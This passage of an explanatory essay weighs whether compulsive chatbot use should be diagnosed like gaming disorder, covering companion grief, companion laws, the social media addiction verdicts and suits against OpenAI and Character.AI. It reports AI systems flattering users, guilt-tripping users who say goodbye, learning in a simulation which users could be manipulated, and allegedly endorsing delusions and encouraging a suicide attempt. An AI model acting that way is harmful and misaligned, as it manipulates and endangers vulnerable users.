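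The line between practical and emotional use is harder to draw in practice than the line around gaming was. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the #Keep4o campaign, in which ChatGPT users protested at the abrupt withdrawal of GPT-4o, a general assistant that some of them loved. Dagnino and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who start using AI for practical tasks may become emotionally involved without noticing. Companion use also varies. *Frictionless Love* (2026) identifies ten roles that companions play for their users, based on 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities.

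A workable definition would therefore have to describe what the person does, such as seeking romance or company from a chatbot, whichever app they use. This difference is a strong argument against a diagnosis of "AI addiction", but it does not rule out a narrower diagnosis.

### Grief or withdrawal?

Heavy gamers who stop playing can become irritable, anxious or low, which researchers call withdrawal. People who lose an AI companion can feel much the same because they are grieving. A rough, simplified way to tell the two apart is whether a substitute helps. Returning to the game should relieve withdrawal, and another game might do nearly as well, but a new companion does little for someone grieving a particular one.

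By that test, much of the distress looks like grief. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez et al., 2026) reviews 14 studies of people whose companions had changed or disappeared. Some users called it murder. Some exported their conversations and tried to rebuild the same companion on another platform, and the review also cites research on people who refused to use any chatbot afterwards. Someone who craved chatbots in general would be unlikely to avoid them all, or to go to the trouble of rebuilding a particular one. But this evidence comes largely from forum posts and interviews, and none of it comes from clinical diagnoses.

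Kelly and colleagues distinguish between grief, dependency and addiction-like use. They argue that when a company shuts down or degrades a supportive chatbot, the distress that follows comes from losing a relationship, "unlike general withdrawal or addiction". They present this as a proposal and accept that one person may have both kinds of distress. Anxiety after losing a companion is better evidence of withdrawal if the person chose to give it up than if the company removed it.

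Users risk losing an AI companion from the start of the relationship. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* lists bankruptcy, a broken device and an unpaid subscription among the possible causes. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), nearly every emotionally attached participant was distressed at the thought of losing shared memories or access to the AI. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) compares such losses with bereavement and finds them harsher in some respects, because every user loses the companion at once, without warning or any hope of reunion, and other people seldom accept that there is anything to mourn.

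Users can sometimes be reunited with a companion they have lost. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that the loss is often ambiguous, because the altered companion may still be there to talk to. Replika removed erotic role play in February 2023 and seven weeks later offered existing users their old companions back, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024).

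Researchers who count grief as withdrawal will classify mourners as addicts. *Frictionless Love* runs this risk. It sorts Reddit posts by six components of addiction, treats anxiety after quitting a chatbot as withdrawal, and relabels tolerance as "attachment to chatbot". Researchers who look only for the components of addiction will tend to find them. In their study of students' social media use, Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues call this reuse of substance addiction criteria the "confirmatory approach".

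This confusion would be less of a problem under ICD-11 than under the American proposal, which counts withdrawal as a symptom. But ICD-11 has no obvious diagnosis for the grief either, since prolonged grief disorder applies only after the death of a person.

The difference matters most in treatment. A doctor might be glad if a publisher closed a game that a patient could not stop playing, but suddenly closing an AI companion can itself do harm. Kelly and colleagues therefore want companies to give notice and wind the service down gradually. They think some form of continued access may be better than even a well-planned ending. Continued access would spare some users grief, but it could prolong a compulsive user's problem, and it would also benefit companies that sell subscriptions. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of a natural end to the relationship as a possible harm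 in itself.

The strongest point in favour of the comparison is that players grieve too. When World of Warcraft's Chinese servers closed in January 2023, after 18 years, players mourned their characters, their friends and the work they had put in. De Freitas, Castelo and their co-authors asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for ever. On a 100-point scale, the users rated their expected mourning at 64 for their companion and 75 for a pet. They expected to mourn a favourite game character less than their companion, but the disappointment they expected at losing each did not differ significantly.

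Replika's chief executive helped to recruit these users through the company's official channels, and about half saw the companion as a partner, so they were probably more devoted than most users. The survey also asked about losing a single game character, which is a smaller loss than losing a whole game and the friends made in it. Companions probably cause more grief than games, but describing one attachment as love and the other as addiction exaggerates the difference.

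### The pace of change

According to Demetrovics and colleagues, researchers were describing internet addiction in 1996. The WHO did not adopt gaming disorder as a diagnosis until 2019. Even the first expert meeting, in August 2014, came almost five years before adoption and more than seven years before the diagnosis took effect. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and withdrew it when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025.

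Research on chatbots moves faster than the WHO but slower than the companies that make them. Dagnino and colleagues searched for studies in July 2025 and published their review a year later. Bergson and colleagues' study appeared in October 2026. Doctors had recorded 24 of its 28 cases after GPT-4o came out, which may reflect that model's flattery or the growth in chatbot use. By the time the study appeared, OpenAI had newer models, and the paper cites simulations in which one of them, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. Any diagnosis would therefore rest partly on evidence about products that no longer exist. The flattering update to GPT-4o lasted less than a week, which was too short for any classification to respond.

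Games come and go quickly, as AI products do, but the definition of gaming disorder has not needed to change as a result. The shooter Concord, for example, closed in September 2024 after 14 days. Similarly, a man who neglects his job to talk to an AI companion shows the same behaviour whichever model is behind it. The speed of change is a reason to make rules that companies can follow from one version to the next, and to avoid naming a diagnosis after a technology. The term "chatbot" could go out of date faster than "internet", which Demetrovics and colleagues already think may be outdated as a term for these problems. They suggest "screen-based devices" instead.

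### Needing to use AI

Most people can give up games without losing a job or failing a course, but giving up AI may be harder. Liu, Zhuang and Wang (2026), in *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?*, call AI an indispensable tool in modern teaching. They surveyed students at two Chinese universities and interviewed eight. Students knew the risks but pointed to academic stress, their peers, the efficiency of the tools and unclear university rules.

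This makes two parts of the gaming definition harder to apply. Giving AI use priority over other activities means little if the AI is being used for coursework, and a student who keeps using it despite harm may be doing what everyone else on the course does. A clearer university policy would probably help that student more than a therapist. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) warns that talk of addiction could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

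But a disorder can involve an activity that people need to do. People with binge eating disorder still have to eat, and the definition of gaming disorder does not require anyone to abstain. Treatment can aim at controlled use. Hu and colleagues had 30 students with mild or moderate risk scores follow an exercise programme for six months. Their scores fell, but the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the exercise.

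Necessity also matters least for romantic use of chatbots, the use that most resembles gaming. An office worker may have to write reports with ChatGPT, but does not need a romantic relationship with it for work. The Taiwanese patient ended the romance but kept using the chatbot. Even practical use may be less necessary than it seems, since volunteers who gave up AI for two weeks in Zhao and colleagues' experiment worked about as much as before.

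## Have regulators and courts needed a diagnosis to act?

Regulators and courts have not needed a recognised diagnosis of chatbot or social media addiction to act. By December 2026, New York, California and China had rules for AI companions in force. A Los Angeles jury had held Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman, and Meta had agreed to pay American states up to $17.1 billion. The laws attach duties to a kind of product, and the courts asked whether a company had designed its product carelessly or misled people about it. The missing diagnosis mattered mainly as a defence argument, which did not persuade the Los Angeles jury.

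### Companion laws in New York and California

New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, applies to any company that operates an AI companion. It defines a companion by its design, as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about the user's personal life. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the operator must tell users they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction (no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The operator must also look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

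The governor's announcement, which Flack Broadcasting reposted, presents the three-hour notice as a way to "interrupt extended use". The interruption is weak because neither the heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial nor the Taiwanese patient with five virtual lovers would normally have chatted for long enough to see it. The notice would also have told the Taiwanese patient something he already knew.

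California's law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not customer service bots or game characters that talk only about the game. Operators must publish a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and warn everyone that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how often they referred users to crisis services, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

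Unlike New York, California lets individuals sue. Under *California SB 243* (2025), a person injured by a violation can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The injury does not have to be a psychiatric illness.

SB 243 comes closest to medicine in requiring operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The law does not specify any methods, according to the legal site Mondaq. Operators have to notice a warning sign, as a teacher might, but do not have to diagnose the user.

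Neither law does much about engagement itself. An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the service more. The legislature dropped that clause before passing the bill. Washington State went further with House Bill 2225, enacted in 2026 and effective from January 2027. It prohibits using manipulative engagement techniques on minors, including having the chatbot show distress when the user wants to end a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues found similar behaviour in their audit of companion apps, and an inspector could test for it the same way, by saying goodbye and reading the reply.

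US senators from both parties introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for under-18s and make companies check users' ages. As with the state laws, nobody would need to show that a child was ill.

### China's rules on dependence

China's rules address dependence much more directly. They cover AI services that simulate human personality and communication in continuous emotional interaction with users. Five government agencies issued them in April 2026, and they came into force on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

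An earlier official framework had already listed "addiction and dependence" on human-like AI as a risk, and the regulators acted on it, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). The draft that they published in December 2025 set out what they wanted companies to do:

- assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the service, and intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction;
- prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use;
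- let users leave easily, and stop when they ask to;
- avoid making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal.

The draft also required each user's separate consent before a company could train a model on their conversations. The Carnegie Endowment considers this the most burdensome operating requirement. This rule would also make it harder for a company to train a model the way Williams and colleagues did in simulation, where the model learned from users' reactions which of them it could manipulate.

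China's final measures keep specific obligations on emotional dependency, the protection of minors and addiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. For minors, they also prohibit content that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits, according to a Xinhua report in Macau Post Daily, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026).

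The draft did not define dependence. It gave no symptoms, minimum duration or test of impairment, so the company would have to decide who was dependent. Even trained psychiatrists in China, interviewing students in person using the ICD-11 definition, agreed only moderately on who had gaming disorder. A company working from chat logs and an undefined term will probably do worse, and it has a commercial reason to find few dependent users. The duties that need no judgement about the user, such as the two-hour prompt and the easy exit, are much simpler to enforce. They resemble China's limits on minors' gaming, which also depend on time and not on symptoms.

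### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. To enforce the Article 5 ban on harmful manipulation, a regulator would have to establish that a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It would also have to show that these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made, and that this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

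The Act also covers techniques that distort behaviour without the company intending it. This matters for chatbots, because training can produce manipulative habits that nobody aimed for. Significant harm is harder to prove. A companion chatbot that replies to a goodbye with an appeal to guilt probably counts as manipulative, but in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment people stayed for less than a minute afterwards. A regulator would need evidence that such replies together cause significant harm over months, and nobody has run that study.

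The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on these bans include an example close to gaming disorder. They describe a game that uses AI to study each child's behaviour and offers personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage excessive play. The guidelines treat such a game as exploiting children's vulnerability. The example does not depend on any child having gaming disorder.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including risks to people's physical and mental well-being. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had breached the Act through addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok had disregarded indicators of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the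 app at night and how often people opened it, and had offered screen-time tools that were easy to dismiss. TikTok could respond before any final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The Commission's closest term to a medical one is "compulsive use", but it applies this to patterns in a population, and nobody had to show that any one teenager had lost control. An earlier case ended without a finding of breach. TikTok had launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. After the Commission raised concerns about addiction, the company made a binding commitment in August 2024 to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU.

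The Digital Services Act is a poor fit for AI companions, because it was written for services that carry other people's content and a companion generates its own. The planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, could fill part of that gap. The Commission wants it to deal with addictive design and manipulative interfaces, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. There is no text yet, so it is unclear what would trigger the law's duties.

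Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to act against the companion app Replika. In February 2023 it ordered the company behind the app to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. The authority was concerned about harm, but its legal grounds for acting were the company's handling of data.

### The first social media trial

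American courts have come closest to needing a diagnosis, because a person who sues must show what harm a product did to them. The first trial began in Los Angeles in February 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old called Kaley, identified in court papers as K.G.M., started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said she became addicted and developed depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in her appearance. Hers was a bellwether case, a test case that shows both sides how juries respond to arguments made in thousands of other suits. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google as defendants.

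Her lawyers sued over design rather than content because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law of 1996, broadly protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They blamed infinite scroll, notifications, short videos and personalised algorithms (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff’s Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial*).

The defence relied heavily on the missing diagnosis. *Google lawyer on YouTube* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, accepted that many professionals believe in social media addiction. But he told jurors that three of Kaley's own providers believed in it and had never diagnosed her with it. Luis Li, for YouTube, showed the jury three boxes of her medical records, about 10,000 pages, and said that none of them described an addiction to YouTube. He also said that she had watched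 an average of 29 minutes a day over five years and had testified that she was not addicted to YouTube.

In a separate New Mexico trial, Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff went further, telling the jury that "social media addiction is not a thing" because it is not in the DSM, the American diagnostic manual, according to Engadget's *Meta really wants you to believe*. The American Psychiatric Association told Engadget that the absence of a listing "does not mean it doesn’t exist".

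Huff's argument is the weaker of the two, because the manual records what psychiatrists have agreed on and the association had never ruled the condition out. Schmidt's argument is harder to answer because it was about this particular patient. According to Fortune (2026), Kaley said she had not raised overuse with her providers because she expected them to tell her to leave the platforms, which she didn't want to do. That is believable, and her therapists may also have been slow to use a label that no manual contains. But one of them treated her for five years without making the diagnosis.

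### What the experts said

The witnesses disagreed about whether Kaley was addicted, but most described a mixture of causes in her life, including her family, bullying and the pandemic.

| Witness | Connection to Kaley | Addicted? | Part played by social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kara Bagot, psychiatrist | Expert for Kaley | Yes | Addictive use harmed her |
| Victoria Burke, therapist | Treated her in 2019 | Made no such diagnosis | A contributing factor, but no opinion on whether Instagram caused her anxiety |
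| Alison Pratt, therapist | Treated her for five years from 2020 | Made no such diagnosis | One contributing factor among several |
| Thomas Suberman, provider | Treated her | Made no such diagnosis | Not the main thread of her problems |
| Dr Krishna, defence expert | Expert for the companies | No | Her health would have been the same without it |

Bagot was therefore the only one to find an addiction, and the defence stressed that she had spent only a few hours with Kaley, according to California Insider's *Social Media Is Changing Children’s Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial*.

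Two of the plaintiff's experts also gave figures for how common the addiction is. Anna Lembke, who runs a Stanford clinic for people with both addiction and mental illness, said around 40% of patients at the university's adolescent recovery clinic now presented with it. Bagot said 25 to 30% of the nearly 12,000 young people in a large American study were addicted. Lembke's figure describes teenagers already in treatment, so it is weak evidence of how common the addiction is among teenagers in general. Bagot's is far above most careful estimates of gaming disorder and probably reflects a loose definition.

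A formal diagnosis might have helped the companies. Krishna told the jury that Kaley had a period of "heavy use" but that her functioning was not impaired because she "was able to attend school every day", according to California Insider. A clinician could use the same argument against a diagnosis of gaming disorder. If social media addiction had an ICD-style entry with strict requirements, the defence could have challenged each one. Without an entry, Bagot could describe an addiction in broader terms, and the jury could weigh her account against other accounts.

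According to Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media addiction not recognized diagnosis* (2026), Burke said that problematic social media use can show itself through other mental health disorders. Kaley similarly sued over depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, which all have diagnoses already, and claimed that the platforms had caused them through addiction.

### The verdict and what followed

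On 25 March 2026, the jury found for Kaley. It decided that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms and that each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing her harm (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%. The suit also alleged that the companies had failed to warn her of the risks (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026).

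Jurors did not have to decide whether social media addiction is a medical condition. California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. This standard is easier to meet than Schmidt's account of Kaley's troubled childhood implied, since a bad home life and a badly designed app can both be substantial factors. But the companies also had a serious argument, because under the same instruction conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, and no experiment can show how Kaley would have turned out without Instagram.

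Meta and Google asked the judge to overturn the verdict, and she refused in June. Both companies challenged the verdict again in July (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). Because this is a single verdict and is under appeal, it is a limited precedent.

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, the New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). That case was mainly about whether Meta had failed to protect young users from child predators, so Huff's argument about the DSM had little bearing on the central charge.

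State attorneys general won the largest changes, and did so without a verdict. Their trial against Meta opened in Oakland in August 2026, and within ten days the company had settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. The settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

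The settlement limits how long teenagers can use Instagram and Facebook each day and blocks their access at night. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) adds that teenagers cannot turn the time limits off and that notifications stay muted during school hours. Meta must also offer them a non-personalised feed, hide like counts by default, estimate users' ages and give an independent auditor access to its data. The settlement does not restrict infinite scroll, although it was prominent in Kaley's case. Meetali Jain of the litigation group Tech Justice Law, quoted by Bansal and Hendrix, objects that the deal relies too much on parents and too little on changing the default algorithms.

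These obligations protect every teenager on the platforms, including the majority who have no problem, but do nothing for adults who cannot stop scrolling.

Individual cases continue, and jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began in late October. The two plaintiffs blamed features such as endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, Snapchat's counter of consecutive days of contact. Meta settled with one of them, an 18-year-old from Mississippi, before the jury was complete, and the case went on against Snap, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026).

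### Lawsuits over chatbots

The first major chatbot case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, and Google that October. She argued that the app was a defective product and that the companies were negligent and had failed to warn of its dangers. According to her complaint, a therapist had diagnosed her son with anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing about the chatbot, so the diagnosis did not lead anyone to the app.

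In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. The companies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies as free speech, but Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat them as speech at that stage. She also allowed the product claims where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. By then Character.AI had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters.

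The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* make similar claims about a general assistant. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* pleads design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, along with unfair competition and wrongful death. Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. The parents allege that OpenAI knew that memory, simulated empathy and sycophancy would endanger vulnerable users and launched GPT-4o anyway. The remedies they seek include an order requiring OpenAI to warn users about psychological dependency (Carrier Management, 2025).

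OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to ThePrint's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*. This supports its defence that it warned him, but his parents could argue that if ChatGPT detected a crisis each time, it could have done something other than continue the conversation.

The later suits concern delusions more than attachment. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions for weeks. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let the estate's case continue despite a parallel one in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling is procedural and does not indicate who will win. In July a man with bipolar disorder sued, alleging that ChatGPT had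 encouraged his manic thinking before a suicide attempt, Carroll (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*. His existing diagnosis will help him show that he was vulnerable, but it will also help OpenAI argue that the illness was the cause.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as deceiving parents and the public by telling them its products were safe when they were not. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and build dependency. A deception claim is attractive to a state because it depends largely on what the company said and knew. The evidence about dependency supports the claim, but the claim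 could succeed without it.

The same week, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private suits in San Francisco, after a dozen earlier ones. A California court is handling many of these suits together.

### What takes the place of a diagnosis

Courts and regulators have used several tests to decide whether a company must change something or pay.

Design defect is the most developed legal theory. In California, a plaintiff can prove a design defect by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the company then shows that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That would be hard to show for some chatbot features. A companion chatbot that pleads with users not to leave does them little good, and a plain goodbye is easy to build. Memory is harder to judge because it makes a chatbot more useful as well as harder to leave.

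A failure-to-warn claim depends on what the company knew. In the Los Angeles trial, Kaley's lawyers showed jurors a Meta study called Project Myst, which they said had found that children who had been through trauma or stress were especially vulnerable to addiction. They also showed messages in which a Meta employee said Instagram was "like a drug". OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of crisis or heightened attachment each week. This is more responsible than keeping the figures private, but it also makes it harder for the company to say it did not know of the risk.

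The AI Act and Washington's law test for manipulation, which depends on the technique a product uses. Researchers can measure that technique without following anyone for a year, as they did in the audit of farewells.

Age is the most common trigger. A company can estimate a user's age far more easily than their state of mind, and voters readily accept that children need protection. But age is a crude substitute for state of mind. Meta's new limits will apply to a contented 17-year-old, while most of these rules don't protect a lonely 50-year-old with several virtual partners.

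### Objections

Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand* (2026) objects on free speech grounds that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as "product design defects". It argues that this approach, if it succeeds, would effectively gut Section 230 without Congress repealing it. The objection is strong against claims about recommendation algorithms, because choosing what to show people is much of what an editor does. It is weaker against claims about night-time notifications, or streaks that users lose by taking a day off, because a platform could drop either without changing what anyone can say or read.

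Courts have not settled which of these laws states may enforce. In its analysis of SB 243, the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that judges had blocked related state laws. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California keep most of a law restricting "addictive feeds" for minors but blocked its rule on like counts. That law defines an addictive feed by how it selects posts, so it applies whether or not any user is addicted.

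Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's content. It probably does not cover a chatbot's replies, because the chatbot generates them itself, and that would make these companies easier to sue. But the most serious allegations against ChatGPT concern what it wrote, so they are harder to present as claims about design. A claim that a chatbot should not endorse a delusion is about what the chatbot says, even if a lawyer calls the tendency to endorse it a design defect.

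Vagueness is mainly a problem for the broader rules. On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared it would amount to a ban on minors using such tools. The undefined term "dependence" in China's rules has the opposite weakness, since a company can interpret it so narrowly that little changes. A medical definition would not necessarily solve either problem, because engineers need rules that specify what to build.

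A diagnosis would not have settled the dispute over causation. Kaley would still have had to prove that a particular design was a substantial factor in the harm she attributed to Instagram. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts have repeatedly rejected the science of addiction behind the verdicts. That criticism is fair when applied to the prevalence figures jurors heard, and trials of chatbots have so far found small average effects.

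Neuroscience News' *Is Social Media Addiction a Clinical Reality?* warns, as critics of gaming disorder did, that loose use of "addiction" can lead to stigma. Lawyers have good reason to use the word, since it is vivid and invites comparison with tobacco, but most of the laws do not use it.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What triggers the duty | Whom it protects | What it requires | Part played by a diagnosis | Status, December 2026 |
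|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | Operating an AI companion | All users | Crisis referrals; notice that it is not human | None | In force since November 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Operating a companion chatbot | All users, with extra duties to known minors | Crisis procedure, warnings, break reminders, annual reports from July 2027 | None | In force since January 2026 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Operating a companion chatbot | All users, especially minors | No manipulative engagement techniques with minors | None | Takes effect January 2027 |
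| GUARD Act (US Congress) | Offering AI companions | Minors | Age checks; no companions for under-18s | None | Bill, introduced October 2025 |
| China's interim measures | Offering human-like emotional interaction to the public | All users, especially minors | Duties on dependence, addiction and content for minors | None | In force since July 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | Everyone, with a separate ban for vulnerable groups | Not selling or using such systems | None | In force since February 2025 |
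| EU Digital Services Act, TikTok case | Systemic risk on a very large platform | All users, especially minors | Assessing and reducing the risk | None, though compulsive use is evidence | Preliminary findings, February 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Not yet defined | Consumers | Not yet defined | Not yet known | Planned |
| K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube | Negligent design; failure to warn | The plaintiff | $6 million in damages | Defence cited its absence | Verdict under challenge |
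| State attorneys general against Meta | Alleged harm to children | Teenagers | Time limits, night blocks, auditor, up to $17.1 billion | None in the terms | Settled August 2026 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Alleged design defect; failure to warn | The family | Terms not public | None for chatbot use | Settled January 2026 |
| *Raine* and later private suits against OpenAI | Alleged design defect; failure to warn | The plaintiffs | Damages and safety changes sought | Existing illnesses bear on causation | Many coordinated in California |
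| State suits against OpenAI | Allegedly false claims of safety | Consumers, especially children | Courts have yet to decide | None | Filed June and October 2026 |

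## What kind of category could AI harms be given?

No single category would cover everyone a chatbot harms. A diagnosis suits compulsive use, but it would miss sudden breakdowns and place no duty on companies. Rules about product features bind companies but don't provide treatment. A code for recording a chatbot's role in an illness needs the least evidence, though it would help future patients more than current ones.

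Two invented users show how the options differ. Leah, 15, has talked to a companion app for about five hours a day for eight months. She is failing at school and has stopped seeing her friends. She once deleted the app but reinstalled it the next morning. The app messages her whenever she has been away for a few hours. Martin, 41, has no psychiatric history. He asks a general-purpose chatbot about some odd coincidences at work. Within a week he is sleeping two hours a night and believes that his employer is sending him coded messages. The chatbot has agreed with him throughout.

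### How the manuals change

According to a presentation to NCVHS (2023), a committee that advises the US government on health statistics, there was no talk of an ICD-12 at the time. A new entry would therefore have to come through an update to ICD-11, which anyone can propose. Under the WHO's reference guide, the proposer registers on an online platform, declares any conflict of interest and writes about 500 words, citing peer-reviewed papers or official meetings. A proposal for a new code must describe the condition and estimate the effect on the statistics. It should also explain how doctors would record such cases if the WHO rejected the proposal. They would record compulsive chatbot use under the residual category, 6C5Y.

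Each year on 28 February the WHO sends the proposals that need expert review to its committees, which comment in two rounds. One committee judges the medical evidence. Another, which includes representatives of member states, judges the effect on the classification and tries to agree on a recommendation by October. The WHO makes the final decision without a vote of the World Health Assembly. In one year the committees dealt with over 380 proposals, according to AIHW's *Health Classifications Update #7* (2025), an Australian government newsletter.

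How long a change to ICD-11 takes depends on its size. The WHO adds new codes at the level of gaming disorder only every five years, but it can add finer detail every year and search terms to the index at any time. It also has a fast track for urgent cases. The WHO could therefore add "compulsive chatbot use" to the index, directing doctors to code 6C5Y, years before it created a separate code. According to the guide, inclusion in the index is not an endorsement of a condition, though a newspaper or a lawyer might well treat it as one.

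Anyone can also propose changes to the American manual, which can be revised at any time, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR*. Most proposals need data on validity, reliability and usefulness to clinicians, and must consider possible harmful consequences. A steering committee reviews them, the public comments on those with enough evidence, and the association's trustees decide. The next edition will be an online "living document", according to WBHM (2026), but the association has set no strict timeline for it.

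The requirement to consider harmful consequences is a good one, because stigma was one of the critics' main worries about gaming disorder. The WHO's list of what a proposal must contain covers evidence, definitions and statistics, but does not mention stigma.

### A diagnosis of its own

A chatbot disorder in ICD-11 would probably take the code 6C52, since the WHO's rules put new entries after a group's existing ones and before the residual codes. Recognition would need studies of patients in treatment whose impairment came from the chatbot and not from another disorder, as Brand and colleagues' criteria for addictive behaviours require. The WHO accepted imperfect research for gaming, but it could cite clinics that had been treating gamers for years, whereas only a handful of chatbot cases have been published.

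A diagnosis modelled on gaming disorder would probably fit Leah. She has tried and failed to stop, the app has displaced her friends, and she carries on although she is failing at school. Eight months is less than the usual twelve, so her doctor would have to judge her case severe to make the diagnosis. The doctor would also have to find out whether she was depressed before she started using the app, because this might change both the diagnosis and the treatment. Martin would not qualify after one week, and he doesn't need the new diagnosis because psychiatrists can already diagnose his psychosis.

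The main danger is that people would be wrongly labelled. Existing questionnaires count many contented heavy users as addicted, and a school or an employer could use them without a doctor. Some people grieving for a lost AI companion would also look like addicts in withdrawal. Patients and clinicians would bear the whole burden of these mistakes, rather than the company that made the product.

A mistake would also be hard to correct. Under the WHO's rules, nobody can change an existing code in a way that affects its meaning, so if the definition turned out to be wrong, the WHO would have to retire the code and create a new one. The WHO also keeps obsolete entries so that old records still make sense. A diagnosis named after chatbots could therefore stay in the classification long after people had stopped using the word.

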